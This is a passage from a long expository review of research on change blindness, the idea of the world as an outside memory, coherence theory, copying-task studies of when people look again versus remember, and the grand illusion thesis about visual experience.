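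Levin, Seiffert and colleagues (2018), in *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn associated with change blindness*, studied people who had a reason to pay attention. Eighty students watched videos teaching them to use online forms and spreadsheets. During each video an icon or coloured area changed, marked by a beep and a tenth of a second of blank screen. Students missed 43% of the changes. In a two-way test, they still chose the correct version 75% of the time when they had missed the change, and 92% when they had noticed it.

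Where students looked did not explain why they missed changes. They had looked at both the old and the new version for at least a sixth of a second each in 60% of the changes they missed and 56% of those they noticed. They did notice changes more often when they looked longer at the new version. So students who missed a change had often seen and remembered something about what changed, but they remembered less than those who noticed, which suggests that both poor memory and failed comparison contributed.

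*Memory for centrally attended changing objects* (2002) reports that, in the person-swap experiments, people who noticed that one experimenter had replaced another remembered both of them better than people who did not notice. Those who missed the swap were often no better than chance at picking either person from a set of photographs. Levin and colleagues contrast this with a study of filmed conversations, where people who missed a change recognised what had changed as accurately as people who saw it. Change blindness therefore seems unlikely to have a single explanation. Some people miss a change because they retained too little about what was there, and others because they did not use what they had retained.

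### Changes that affect people who do not report them

Stored information might also influence behaviour without reaching awareness. In Hollingworth and Henderson's first two experiments, students sometimes failed to report that another object of the same kind had replaced the original. When their eyes returned to the replacement, they looked at it for an average of 652 milliseconds, compared with 507 for unchanged objects. The difference was significant only when the two experiments were combined, and there was no reliable effect for rotated objects or replacements of a different kind. But Hollingworth, Williams and Henderson had found a larger difference, about 250 milliseconds, with line drawings in *To see and remember* (2001). Hollingworth and Henderson also cite 1998 work by Mary Hayhoe and colleagues as evidence that changes can affect people who do not report them.

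A moved object can have a similar effect. In a 2010 study by Võ, Zwickel and Schneider, described in Goethe University Frankfurt's *Object and Scene Memory*, people looked more often and for longer at an object that had moved, and at the place it had left, whether or not they noticed the move. To react to the empty place, they must have retained something about what had been there.

Thornton and Fernandez-Duque (2002), in *Converging evidence for the detection of change without awareness*, treat conscious noticing as only one possible effect of a change that the visual system has registered. In one experiment, people saw 8, 12 or 16 rectangles, then a blank screen, then the same rectangles with one rotated by 90 degrees. The display then highlighted the rotated rectangle and the one directly opposite, and people had to choose which had changed, guessing if necessary. They chose correctly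 more often than chance even when they said they had seen no change.

Mitroff, Simons and Franconeri (2002), in *The Siren Song of Implicit Change Detection*, repeated the main experiments of this kind, got the same results, and argued that conscious processes could explain them. One such process is elimination. Suppose someone can monitor four of eight rectangles and sees none of them rotate. The change must have happened among the other four. There is a four in seven chance that the person was monitoring the rectangle opposite the changed one and can rule it out. If they guess the rest of the time, they will be right on 79% of such trials without having registered the change.

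Mitroff and colleagues also challenged an experiment in which people searched for a digit that kept changing. Adding digits to the display slowed people less when the change was large, and the original experimenters concluded that large changes could attract attention before people were aware of them. But people may be more likely to overlook a small change when they reach it, and then have to search the display again. Thornton and Fernandez-Duque reply that the advantage for large changes disappeared when the blank between displays lasted 300 milliseconds instead of 80, which this explanation would not predict without further assumptions.

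A third dispute concerned why people who saw an object twice and said it was the same both times answered more slowly when it had in fact changed. Mitroff and colleagues suggested that people were less confident on those trials because they had some conscious suspicion of a change, and found a weak correlation (0.28) between speed and confidence. But Thornton and Fernandez-Duque point out that registering the change unconsciously might also have made people less confident. The measurements therefore didn't settle whether the process was conscious.

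Fernandez-Duque and Thornton (2003) answered criticisms of their work with further data in *Explicit mechanisms do not account for implicit localization and identification of change*. Even if the effect is real, it seems limited. In unpublished experiments, Thornton and Fernandez-Duque found no sign of it when a demanding second task drew people's attention away from the rectangles. Mitroff and Simons found none when people could move their eyes to search a complex display. Thornton and Fernandez-Duque suggest that the effect may require people to spread some attention over the whole display.

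Brain recordings don't depend on what people choose or say, but they are also hard to interpret. In *Event-related potentials reveal rapid registration of features of infrequent changes during change blindness*, Lyyra, Wikgren and Astikainen (2010) showed 13 people a photograph repeatedly, with an altered version appearing one time in five. Before people noticed the difference, their electrical brain responses to the two versions differed 60 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Lyyra and colleagues doubt that such an early difference reflects detection of the change itself. The brain may have been responding to the altered features, or responding more strongly because it had grown used to the original ones. Either way, the altered features were reaching the visual system. *Explicit behavioral detection of visual changes develops without their implicit neurophysiological detectability*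 (2012), by the same three researchers and a fourth, reported that people can come to notice changes without an earlier unconscious signal of this kind.

Scrivener, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Sensing and seeing associated with overlapping occipitoparietal activation in simultaneous EEG-fMRI*, examined trials on which people said that a coloured square had changed but could not say which quarter of the display it was in. Visual and parietal areas were more active on these trials than when people missed the change completely. Scrivener and colleagues take this as evidence that people were partially aware of the change, not merely more inclined to say yes. But saying yes may itself be associated with different brain activity. The paper cites an earlier imaging study in which people who wrongly reported a change showed similar activity to people who correctly detected one. Scrivener and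 colleagues' own experiment produced too few false reports to make this comparison with brain-wave data.

### Remembering a difference and seeing a change

Simons and Rensink distinguish between seeing a change happen and noticing a difference afterwards. They use this distinction to warn against the opposite mistake, which is to treat everything that helps people work out that something has changed as part of what they see at the moment. In one of the slow-change scenes, many people do not notice a building fading away but realise it had gone when they see the original picture again, possibly by drawing on long-term memory.

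This distinction bears on Hollingworth and Henderson's results. They took students' detections as evidence against Rensink's view that people see a change only if they are attending to the object when it changes. But in their first experiment, 93% of detections came when the student's eyes had returned to the object or within one eye movement of doing so, and the average delay was 5.7 seconds. That seems much more like remembering a notepad and finding a notebook than seeing one turn into the other. Rensink could accept all of these detections and still hold that seeing a change as it happens requires attention.

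Hollingworth and Henderson think that people relied mostly on long-term memory. They count this memory as part of the brain's representation of the scene because people build it up and use it while they are looking. This seems right about storage, because a record of the notepad is in the brain whichever memory system holds it. But the record could be stored without contributing to what the person is experiencing.

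These records also don't have to belong to a single detailed model of the scene. People seem to acquire them object by object, and how good they are depends on what people expected to find. Hollingworth and Henderson describe a 1979 experiment by Alinda Friedman in which people studied drawings of six familiar places for 30 seconds each. When a later drawing showed a different example of an object that belonged in the place, people recognised that the drawing had changed only 25% of the time, compared with 60% when the object was unlikely to be there.

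Hollingworth and Henderson also reject the idea that the brain pastes successive glimpses into one picture. In an experiment they describe, grey bars covered half of a scene, then shifted during a saccade to cover the other half. Every point in the image changed, yet people noticed less than 3% of the time. By Simons and Rensink's argument, even this result does not rule out that the brain stores a complete picture but never compares it with the next one. The failures to fuse dots or lines across a saccade are better evidence against such a picture, because those tasks did not depend on noticing a change.

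## The world as an outside memory: looking in place of storing

If the brain does not combine its glimpses, something else has to explain why a kitchen or a street seems to be there all at once. Several years before the flicker experiment, O'Regan (1992) offered an explanation in *Solving the "real" mysteries of visual perception*. He criticised the classical theories of how the brain makes up for the eye's defects, and suggested treating the outside world as a kind of memory store that people consult by moving their eyes. He describes seeing as probing the environment "as though it were a continuously available external memory", in a passage that Noë and colleagues quote with approval.

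### Looking something up

Suppose someone slicing bread in a kitchen wonders whether the kettle is on. They look at the kettle, or just shift their attention to it if their eyes are already near it. They see that its light is glowing and go back to slicing. A fraction of a second later, their eyes are on the knife, and the new image has replaced that of the kettle. If they need to know again in a minute, they look again. The brain kept the answer for as long as it was useful and did not store the kettle's appearance.

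In O'Regan's description, the viewer gets the answer from what is already on the retina and moves the eyes only if necessary. Attention therefore matters as much as gaze. O'Regan and Noë compare the process with ordinary remembering. A person in an office knows a great deal about their home, but while they think about the kitchen, the bedroom is not on their mind, though they can recall it at once. In their account, seeing is also a matter of turning to one of many things within reach, except that these things are outside the head.

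In *Memory as an inside world*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette recasts the argument as a problem in building a robot whose movable eye is sharp only in the middle. The robot could get a detailed picture by scanning the whole scene and storing the images, but this would be slow for a human eye. If the sharp patch is two degrees across, a view 60 degrees wide and 40 degrees high contains 600 such patches, and visiting each one once at four fixations a second would take two and a half minutes. By then someone might have moved the kettle, making the stored image wrong. Looking at the kettle itself avoids both the scanning and the risk of relying on an old image.

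The idea had forerunners. O'Regan later linked it to the work of Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain and had written about "conditional readiness for action." In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot should use the world as its own best model and keep sensing it, so that it doesn't have to update an internal map.

Smeets and Brenner, in *The absence of representations causes inconsistencies in visual perception*, argue from perceptual errors. If the brain took all its answers from one inner model, they should agree with each other, but they might not if it looked up each fact separately. After staring at a waterfall, for example, people see the rocks beside it drift upwards without getting any higher. This is suggestive, but a brain that stored motion and position in separate inner records could make the same mistake.

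### Why the whole scene seems present

If people process only a small part of a scene at a time, it is puzzling that they do not feel surrounded by gaps. O'Regan and Noë ask how anyone would discover a gap. To check whether you are seeing everything in the room, you would turn your attention to the lamp, then the curtains, then the rug. You would see each one, because attending to a thing is what makes you see it, so the check can never fail, however little you were seeing before.

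Nigel Thomas used a refrigerator light as a comparison. The light is on whenever anyone opens the door, so a person who kept checking would conclude that it was always on. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had called a similar mistake the "immanence illusion", in which an answer that comes without noticeable delay seems to have been in the mind already.

The comparison to a refrigerator light, which is on whenever someone opens the door to check, is a good reply to the argument that the brain must contain a full picture because the scene seems complete. The scene would seem complete whether or not the brain contained one. But for the same reason, the comparison can't show that the light is off when the door is shut. A camera left inside a real refrigerator could settle the question, but settling it for vision would require a way to measure what people experience without drawing their attention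 to it.

O'Regan and Noë are not entirely consistent about what counts as seeing. At one point they treat it as current processing, writing that a person does not actually see an object without attending to it, even when its image is on the retina and early visual processes are analysing it. A few paragraphs later they treat it as access, writing that people really do see the whole scene because the slightest movement of the eye or attention makes any part of it available. O'Regan's wording also shifted. In 1992 he called the apparent richness of the visual world a kind of illusion, but in *No evidence for neural filling-in* (1998) he wrote that vision is perhaps not an illusion, though it is not "pictorial". The proposal about storage is compatible with either description.

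Easy access cannot be the whole explanation, because people have easy access to many things that do not seem visually present. O'Regan and Noë give the example of standing with your back to a precipice. You feel keenly that it is there and could turn round to see it, but its presence is much less vivid than when you are looking down. They attribute part of the difference to transients, the flickers produced when something in front of you moves. These draw your attention to the movement, so you seem to be keeping an eye on everything at once. There is no comparable signal when you forget something you have learned, such as a Latin noun that slips from memory overnight.

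In *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) call this power to seize attention "alerting capacity" and suggest that it comes in degrees. Pain has a great deal of it, while being rich has very little, because although a rich person can do many things with money, nothing alerts them when their bank account runs empty. They conclude that the feeling of being rich is only partly sensory.

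### Why changes go unseen

One weakness of a store outside the head is that it doesn't preserve what it used to contain. If someone secretly rewrites a page of your notebook, you will later read the new text without suspecting anything. Likewise, once a parked car has gone, nothing in the street shows that it was there, so a person who relied on the street to store the car's position would have nothing to compare with what they see now.

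Normally the alarm makes up for this. O'Regan and colleagues therefore predict that if something disables the alarm, people should miss large changes to any part of the scene they are not currently dealing with. Blank screens, blinks, mud splashes and slow changes all disable it.

By 2005, the results this predicted were already known. Still, O'Regan and Noë report that the idea of an outside memory prompted the change-blindness experiments. Rensink, looking back, gives more credit to Grimes's pictures that changed during saccades. Both accounts could be right, since Rensink and O'Regan worked together on the flicker experiment.

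The proposal also explains the results of the flicker experiment, in which people found a change quickly when the alarm worked or when they had a word cue to where to look, and slowly when they had neither. But these results don't show that people use the world as an outside memory. As Simons and Rensink pointed out, a brain that stored the whole scene but never compared the old version with the new would miss changes too. O'Regan and Noë offer their wider theory of vision as a framework that experiments can't test directly. It is easier to test the narrower claim that people look again at things they could have remembered, and experiments on copying patterns of blocks have measured how often they do.

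### What has to stay inside

A brain that uses the world as an outside memory still needs some inner states. To consult a scene, a person needs some idea of what to look for and where to look, much as a library visitor needs a question and a way to find the shelves.

People examine the light on a kettle only when they wonder about it or when a transient, a sudden visual change, draws their attention to it. The brain must therefore keep track of the current task and how much of it is already done.

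People who look at things instead of remembering them also need to know where to look. Some of this knowledge comes from the scene itself, because a kettle's blurred shape at the edge of view is enough to direct the eyes to it. But a cupboard behind them is out of view, so to turn straight to it they must have some memory of the room's layout, even if that memory contains nothing about the cupboard's colour or the pattern on its doors.

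The gist of a scene, as psychologists call its general character, tells people what to expect there. Someone who recognises a room as a kitchen knows roughly what it contains and where such things usually are. People pick up gist too quickly for eye movements to help. O'Regan and Noë describe experiments by Mary Potter in which people could pick out a target picture from a series shown at one picture every 125 milliseconds. Simon Thorpe and colleagues found that 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, the brain's electrical activity already differed depending on whether the photograph contained an animal.

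O'Regan and Noë argue that these results are compatible with their theory that seeing is a way of exploring, because words and animals are so familiar that a few distinctive features are enough to identify them. They cite an experiment by O'Regan and Tatjana Nazir to show how much harder it is to identify unfamiliar shapes. Participants had to learn to tell apart three symbols resembling Chinese characters. They could look at the middle of a symbol for as long as they liked, but it vanished as soon as their eyes moved. Participants needed hundreds of trials, and even then they often failed to recognise a symbol that appeared half a degree away from where they had learned it.

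People found the procedure irritating, which may have slowed their learning, but irritation does not explain why such a small shift undid what they had learned. They seem to have learned something closer to a pattern at one place on the retina than to a shape. In ordinary life, people presumably learn what a kettle looks like by moving their eyes over many kettles. They then use that long-term knowledge every time they look, so they can learn a great deal from a brief glance.

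A few items must be remembered from one glance to the next. To compare two cups, for example, a person must still remember something about the first when their eyes reach the second. Visual working memory can hold this kind of information for a few objects.

### Coherence theory

In 2000, Rensink published a specific model of such a division of labour, called coherence theory. Its three parts are early vision, attention and a system that keeps track of the setting.

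Early vision processes the whole image at once. Several times a second, it turns the light on the retina into a dense array of what Rensink calls proto-objects, fragments such as a patch of surface with a certain colour and slant. These can be quite detailed, but they fade within a few hundred milliseconds once the light that produced them has gone, and whatever appears next at the same place on the retina replaces them.

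Attention gathers a few proto-objects and holds them together as a single object. Rensink compares it to a hand. While attention holds the proto-objects, they have coherence, meaning that they belong together in space and count as one continuing thing over time. If the image disappears briefly and comes back different, the person sees that object change. When attention lets go, the object dissolves into proto-objects again, and the earlier attention leaves little or no trace in the visual system.

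The setting system works without attention to particular objects. It supplies the scene's gist and rough layout, which last longer than the proto-objects and help direct attention to the next object.

In the flicker experiment, early vision would produce a detailed array for the original picture, lose it during the blank, and produce another for the altered picture. Most viewers would soon attend to the helicopter because it matters to the scene. If they were attending to it when it moved, they would see the same helicopter jump. At first, nobody would be attending to the railing. Its proto-objects would vanish and new ones would replace them. Since nothing connected the two sets, the viewer would see a railing both times and no change. The gist and layout would not help either, because lowering the railing by three degrees barely changes them.

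Rensink calls the result a virtual representation. Only one or a few objects have a coherent representation at any moment, but any object can have one as soon as the person needs it, so for most purposes the person can act as if everything were represented coherently. This works only if the scene stays available and attention can reach the right place quickly. Change blindness experiments interfere with the second condition by removing the transient that would have guided attention.

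Coherence theory is more precise than O'Regan's proposal. It also differs in an important way, since it requires only that the brain be unable to make most detail last, not that it hold little detail. A person might therefore use the world as an outside memory while briefly holding a great deal of information inside.

The claim that people remember little about an object once their attention moves away fits less well with Hollingworth and Henderson's results on memory for objects that people had looked at. Even if those memories play no part in seeing a change happen, people retain more from a scene than its layout and gist.

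### Whether it deserves to be called a memory

A letter in a closed drawer is also available. Its owner knows where it is and can read it within seconds, but nobody would say they see it. If the scene seems present because people can consult it, the letter should seem present too.

O'Regan and Noë discuss a similar case, an object in a box on a desk. They reply that opening the box would change what you see, but you lack the knowledge typical of seeing, namely that a blink or a small eye movement would change the input from the object in a characteristic way. The 2005 paper adds that the contents of another room have no alerting capacity. If someone tore up the letter in the drawer, no transient would draw its owner's attention. Partly hidden objects are an intermediate case, because a slight head movement brings more of them into view. O'Regan and Noë cite a 1989 study by Helene Intraub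 and Michael Richardson, who found that people shown a close-up picture tend to remember having seen more of the scene than the picture showed.

The reply reasonably explains why the drawer is different, but it changes the proposal. Being able to look something up is no longer enough to explain why it seems present. The person must also understand how looking would affect what they see, which the comparison with a memory store leaves out. O'Regan and Noë add this requirement through a broader theory, in which seeing is the practical mastery of regularities in how looking affects what we see, called sensorimotor contingencies.

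Another difficulty is that people seem to see things when they have no scene to consult. They can picture a familiar room with their eyes shut, and in dreams they seem to see whole landscapes. This might suggest that the brain can produce a detailed picture, and that it may do the same when people are awake.

O'Regan and Noë doubt that dreams are as pictorial as people report. They point out that dreamed detail is unstable, and the writing on a card may change each time the dreamer looks at it. They take this as a sign that the brain can't hold a visual world steady without the real one to consult. The 2005 paper proposes that a dreamer can do without the detail by wrongly assuming that more would appear if they looked. A brain could produce this assumption much more easily than a complete landscape, and a sleeping person can't easily discover the mistake.

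This shows that dreams are compatible with an outside memory. It does not rule out the rival explanation that the brain generates pictures but does so badly, since that would also make writing in dreams keep changing. Taking for granted that there is more to see is itself an inner state about the scene, though it contains far less than a picture.

The most serious difficulty is that people use ordinary memory to recall how things were, whereas a scene mostly shows how things are. Some outside stores do record the past. Brette's example is the slime mould, a brainless organism that leaves a trail as it crawls and uses it to avoid places it has already visited. A kitchen doesn't usually keep such a trail, so looking at the kettle won't show where it stood an hour ago.

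Ryan and Cohen (2002), in *The existence of internal visual memory representations*, object that memory research has already demonstrated inner visual representations, however much people rely on the world as an outside memory. In one experiment, for example, pedestrians gave directions to someone with a striped basketball. The ball was gone by the time the experimenter asked about it, so those who described its colours must have stored them.

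Defenders of the outside memory can accept the evidence that people remember basketballs and notepads. O'Regan and Noë explain the idea by comparing it with what people remember about their homes, so they take ordinary memory for granted. Noë and colleagues also allow that guiding action might turn out to require inner models of the world, and leave that question to experiment. But these defenders deny that the brain has to build a detailed model before a person can see a detailed scene, and the evidence doesn't contradict them. It does conflict with the more radical idea that people store almost nothing because they can always look.

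A person in a familiar kitchen can often get the same information about the kettle by looking at it or by remembering it. Looking takes a little time and sometimes a turn of the head. Remembering requires effort to store the information in the first place, and the memory may be out of date.

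## When people look again and when they remember

Psychologists use copying tasks to measure how people choose between looking and remembering. Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe and Jeff Pelz published the best-known version in 1995, in *Memory Representations in Natural Tasks*. As in the block-copying experiment on change blindness, people used a mouse to copy a pattern of coloured blocks, called the model, by dragging blocks from a supply area into an empty workspace. They could memorise several blocks at once or look back at the model whenever they liked.

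People copying a model made of blocks looked back at it often. *Acquisition vs. Memorization Trade-Offs Are Modulated by Walking Distance and Pattern Complexity* (Hardiess, Basten and Mallot, 2011) reports that the most common way to copy a block was to look at the model, pick up a block, look at the model again and then put the block down. Presumably the first look gave them the colour and the second the position. People copied about 35% of the blocks this way, holding one feature at a time, which is far less than visual working memory allows. When Ballard and colleagues moved the model further away for two participants, they looked back less often.

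### Making people wait for a look

If people treat the scene as an outside memory, as O'Regan proposed in 1992, they should use it less when they have to wait to see it. Somai, Schut and Van der Stigchel (2019), in *Evidence for the world as an external memory*, tested this in two experiments with 12 people each. Participants copied a model grid containing six shapes. Whenever their eyes crossed to the model's side of the screen, the computer hid the model for 200, 1500 or 3000 milliseconds.

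In the first experiment, people looked at the model about 2.0 fewer times per trial with the 1500-millisecond wait than with the shortest one, and about 2.3 fewer times with the 3000-millisecond wait. They also studied the model for longer. But the shapes were easy to name, so people might have been remembering words. Somai and colleagues repeated the experiment with meaningless shapes, and the number of looks fell by 2.4 and 3.3 with the same two waits.

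Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues (2024), in *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability*, found a stronger preference for looking again over remembering. When the model was always visible, 23 people made a median of 7.66 looks to copy six shapes. In other trials, the computer hid the model at regular intervals. Even when it was hidden two-thirds of the time, people made 6.63 looks and correctly placed only 0.97 shapes per look. Their eyes settled on more points in the model during each look, so they were probably trying to take in more, but this hardly increased the number of shapes they placed.

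However, people lost little time when the model was hidden in this way. They could keep placing shapes, and they spent only about a second per trial staring at the spot where the model would reappear. They also had little time to study it once it reappeared. In a second experiment with 15 other people, Hoogerbrugge and colleagues made participants wait for the model but then let them look for as long as they wanted. People placed 1.35 shapes per look without a wait and between 2.4 and 2.7 with a wait of about two seconds. Whether the wait was always the same length or varied unpredictably made no detectable difference.

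### A simple model of the costs

A small calculation shows why a short wait might change how people copy. Suppose someone has to copy *n* items and takes in *k* of them at each look. They need *n*/*k* looks, each with a cost *c*. Remembering also has a cost for each item, *m*(*k*), which rises with the number of items they take in at once. The total cost is:

(*n*/*k*)*c* + *n* · *m*(*k*)

In an invented example with six items, remembering takes 0.2 seconds per item when a person takes in one at a time, 0.6 seconds when they take in two and 1.5 seconds when they take in three.

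| Items per look | Total cost if a look costs 0.5 s | Total cost if a look costs 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 s | 22.2 s |
| 2 | 5.1 s | 14.1 s |
| 3 | 10.0 s | 16.0 s |

When a look takes half a second, copying one item at a time is fastest. With a three-second wait added, copying two at a time is fastest. With these numbers, the best choice changes from one item to two when a look takes 0.8 seconds, and from two to three only when it takes 5.4 seconds. A short wait can therefore have a large effect while a further increase has none. The first experiment by Somai and colleagues fits this pattern, since the 1500- and 3000-millisecond waits had similar effects, but in their second experiment the longer wait further reduced looking.

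People in the second experiment by Hoogerbrugge and colleagues also went from about one item per look to about two. Because the model's numbers are invented, this match in size is not evidence for the model. The model does predict that people will take in more at each look when looking takes more time or effort, and less when remembering does.

Koolhaas, Zack and colleagues (2025), in *The cost-based balancing of sampling versus remembering in a naturalistic task*, used a shopping game to vary how long it took to check a list and how long people had to remember it. Twenty-seven people bought ten items from a list they could not see while in the shop. When they had to wait five seconds for the list to appear, they studied it for longer and bought more items per visit. When the wait came before the shop appeared instead, checking the list was still slow, but people also had to remember the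 items for five seconds longer. They relied on memory more than they did without a wait, but less than when the wait came before the list. The results come from a conference abstract and are based on a test for a trend across the three conditions.

*The rise and fall of memories* (Sahakian, Gayet and colleagues, 2025) also offers some evidence about why it takes more effort to remember several items. In one experiment, 46 people copied patterns while seeing only one item of the model at a time. Looking at an item for longer improved their chances of placing it, up to about 750 milliseconds. Viewing beyond that mainly helped with items they placed after a long delay. Someone who takes in three items has to remember the last one while placing the other two, so they may need to study it for longer. But extra viewing did not make memories last longer in two further experiments, where the computer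 set the viewing times and people had to answer. The benefit may depend on people being free to decide whether a memory is good enough to use.

### Walking and turning

In ordinary life, people often have to move to look again, so movement is a less artificial obstacle than a wait. Hardiess and colleagues had 48 students copy patterns of six large Lego bricks. The model, the supply of bricks and the workspace were in separate boxes on stands, either 2.25 or 4.5 metres apart, and the students could carry only one brick at a time.

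People relied on memory much more than they had on a screen. They went to the model only two or three times per pattern, and used the two-look method for fewer than 2% of bricks. After their first visit to the model, they placed more bricks in a row from memory when the boxes were further apart (for simple patterns, 3.2 compared with 2.6). They placed fewer when the pattern was complex and therefore harder to remember. The cost model predicts both results.

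Hardiess and colleagues also measured how long each strategy took. When people placed more bricks from memory, they studied the model for longer at the start but spent less time walking. Total time was lowest with a mixture of relying on memory and looking again. The fastest mixture varied between conditions in much the same way as people's choices did, which suggests that time was one factor in those choices.

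In *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory* (Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre, 2021), 24 people in virtual reality copied arrangements of eight unfamiliar objects. To copy an object, they needed two features, what it was and where it went. When the arrangement they were copying was in line with the workspace, in 60% of cases they used only one feature before looking again. They usually picked up the right object and then checked where to put it. When they had to turn 135 degrees to see the arrangement, they most often used two features, enough to copy one object. They used four features, enough for two objects, only 10% of the time.

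### Saving time or saving effort

On a screen, people often don't choose the mixture of looking and remembering that takes the least time, so they aren't simply trying to finish quickly. Hardiess and colleagues report that in the original block-copying experiment, people preferred a method that took three seconds per block to one that relied more on memory and took half as long. Draschkow and colleagues found that people finished sooner when they used more memory, although the benefit levelled off at two or three features.

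Somai and colleagues expected people to use the waits efficiently, so that copying time, excluding the waits, would be no longer when the waits were longer. Instead, it was 5.6 seconds longer with the 3000-millisecond wait than with the 200-millisecond wait in the first experiment, and 6.8 seconds longer in the second. They concluded that relying more on memory did not save time, and that people were trying to avoid the trouble of consulting the model.

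That conclusion depends on leaving out the waits, because people who look less often also wait less often. In the second experiment, people made 3.3 fewer looks with the longest wait, which was three seconds. This saved them about 10 seconds of waiting, more than the 6.8 seconds they lost elsewhere. With the 1500-millisecond wait, they saved about 3.7 seconds of waiting and lost 4.1 seconds elsewhere. By this rough calculation, looking less often may have saved time overall with the three-second wait, but not with the 1500-millisecond wait. The calculation assumes that if people had kept looking as often, the rest of the task would have taken no longer than it did with the 200-millisecond wait.

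The model gives a similar result even for someone who cares only about time. When each look includes a three-second wait, the fastest plan takes 5.1 seconds outside the waits, compared with 4.2 seconds when looking is quick. The preference for the slower method in the original experiment is harder to explain. One possible explanation is that remembering takes effort as well as time, so the model should give it more weight. But if that weight can be set as high as necessary, the model can explain any amount of looking. Testing the model therefore requires a separate measure of effort.

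Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu reported a contrary result in 2004. People in their experiments programmed a simulated video recorder and could check details on the screen, such as a programme's channel and start time. When checking took slightly more effort than recalling, people tended to rely on memory, even though it was imperfect and led to more mistakes. Gray and Fu argued that people choose whichever method takes less effort at that moment, with no special preference for looking.

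This conflicts with the idea that people use as little memory as possible, but it is compatible with the cost model. A channel number is easy to hold in mind as a word, whereas an arrangement of blocks is not. People may therefore rely on memory for the channel number and on the screen for the blocks.

### Looking again at something already known

People who place one item and then look back at the model may still remember others. Sahakian, Gayet and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mountains of memory in a sea of uncertainty* by interrupting people on their way back to the model. Participants worked on a darkened screen where they could see only the area around the mouse pointer. Just before they reached the model, they sometimes had to choose which of two items belonged in a square they had not yet copied. They chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.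 Another group, interrupted just after looking at the model, chose correctly 82% of the time.

People therefore looked back at the model while they still remembered useful information about it. A person can look at something again without having forgotten it, just as they can miss a change and still remember what was there before.

In another condition, Sahakian and colleagues made the visible area move slowly towards the model, which delayed each look at it by about 1.7 seconds. People looked 2.7 times per trial instead of 4.8. They placed more items correctly before their first mistake (2.0 instead of 1.3), which suggests they had stored more. They also made more than three times as many errors per look, because they kept trying after placing all the items they were sure of. Sahakian and colleagues propose that people act on a memory only when their confidence in it passes an "action threshold",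 and that this threshold falls when looking takes more time or effort. If so, the number of items people place per look depends on both their caution and what they have stored.

People also keep checking things they have seen many times. In *Persistent resampling of external information despite 25 repetitions* (Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues, 2024), 15 people searched crowded displays for one, two or four target shapes. The targets stayed the same for 25 searches in a row, and people could look at them at the side of the screen. On the last search, people still checked the targets an average of 1.8 times when there were four, about 0.5 times when there were two, and almost never when there was one.

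In a second experiment with 14 people, the computer removed the targets after 15 searches. People did not become significantly slower or less accurate, though the statistical evidence that accuracy stayed the same was weak. They seem to have known the targets well enough to search without checking them. While the targets were available, people checked them more often after making a mistake and when the display contained no target. Hoogerbrugge and colleagues suggest that people often looked to become more confident in what they remembered. Some of these looks may still have been useful, because people later had more trouble recognising the sets of targets they had checked most often.

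### Differences between people

People differ widely around these averages, and the differences are stable. In *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour*, Kumle, Li and colleagues (2026) combined results from 220 people who had copied objects in virtual reality. Those who relied more on memory when the model was straight ahead also tended to do so when they had to turn 90 degrees to see it (a rank correlation of 0.73). Thirty people did the task again about a week later, and their tendencies were much the same. People who used more memory also finished sooner, although memory may not have been the reason.

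In the 100 people for whom Kumle and colleagues had separate test scores, working memory capacity and control of attention together explained only about 8% of the variation in how much memory people used, although one might expect those with larger working memories to look back less.

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Memory Use*, found no relationship between memory capacity and memory use among 60 people who had unlimited time to copy patterns of tilted bars. Among another 60 people, who had a 30-second limit, those with a higher capacity unexpectedly placed fewer bars per look, mostly because they kept more consistently to one at a time. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these people were better at sticking to a way of working, but did not measure this directly. The amount of memory that people use when they can look again is evidently a poor guide to how much they have.

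### The inner store behind the outer one

Even someone who looks at the model twice for every block has to remember the colour until they find a matching block, and then the position until they put the block down. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* points out that looking more often reduces how much a person must remember, but each eye movement requires the brain to update its record of where things are, and errors in these updates can build up.

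People with damaged memory can partly make up for it by looking more often. Böing, Ten Brink and colleagues (2023), in *Eye Movements as Proxy for Visual Working Memory Usage*, gave a copying task to 24 patients with Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine and usually linked to heavy drinking. When they could look freely at the model they were copying, the patients looked at it 2.14 times for each shape they placed correctly, compared with 1.59 times for 27 people without memory problems. Almost all the patients could finish the task, though more slowly.

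Both groups looked less often when they had to wait two seconds before each look. The patients still needed 1.2 looks per correct shape, compared with 0.77 for the others. They also made disproportionately more mistakes and often ran out of time. Looking more often had helped them when looking was quick, but they could not switch to memory as effectively when they had to wait. After correcting for the number of tests, Böing and colleagues did not find that the patients with the worst memory scores looked most often. The comparison between the groups is therefore better evidence that memory matters than the differences among the patients are.

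These experiments show that people can act on a scene without first storing most of it, and that their preference for looking again over remembering is flexible. They do not measure how much of the scene people experience. A person who copies one block at a time might see the whole pattern at each look but use only one part of it.

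## Is the richness of visual experience an illusion?

O'Regan remarked in 1992 that the richness of the visual world is a kind of illusion. Philosophers and psychologists came to call this kind of view the grand illusion, but the phrase has had at least four meanings: that the world is not as it looks, that the brain lacks a detailed inner model of it, that people experience less of a scene than they think they do, and that they overestimate their ability to notice changes. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

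The claim about the world is the easiest to dismiss. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen, in *The Grand Grand Illusion Illusion* (2002), points out that experiments on perceivers can hardly show what the world is like, and that the world really does contain rich detail. The claim about the brain concerns storage, and experiments on memory bear on it directly. The grand illusion thesis proper is the claim that people are wrong about how much they visually experience.

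### From a missing model to a missing experience

The main argument for the thesis starts from how vision seems and reaches its conclusion by way of the brain:

1. People seem to experience the whole scene in front of them in detail.
2. To experience a scene in detail, a person must have a detailed inner representation of it.
3. The brain has no such representation.
4. So people do not experience the scene in the detail they think they do.

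In 1995 Blackmore, Brelstaff and colleagues offered evidence for step 3 in *Is the richness of our visual world an illusion?* They showed people a black-and-white photograph for two seconds and then another, which was either identical or different in one respect, such as how much milk was in a glass. Sometimes the second photograph appeared in the same place as the first, and sometimes it was eight degrees away in a random direction, so that people had to move their eyes to see it.

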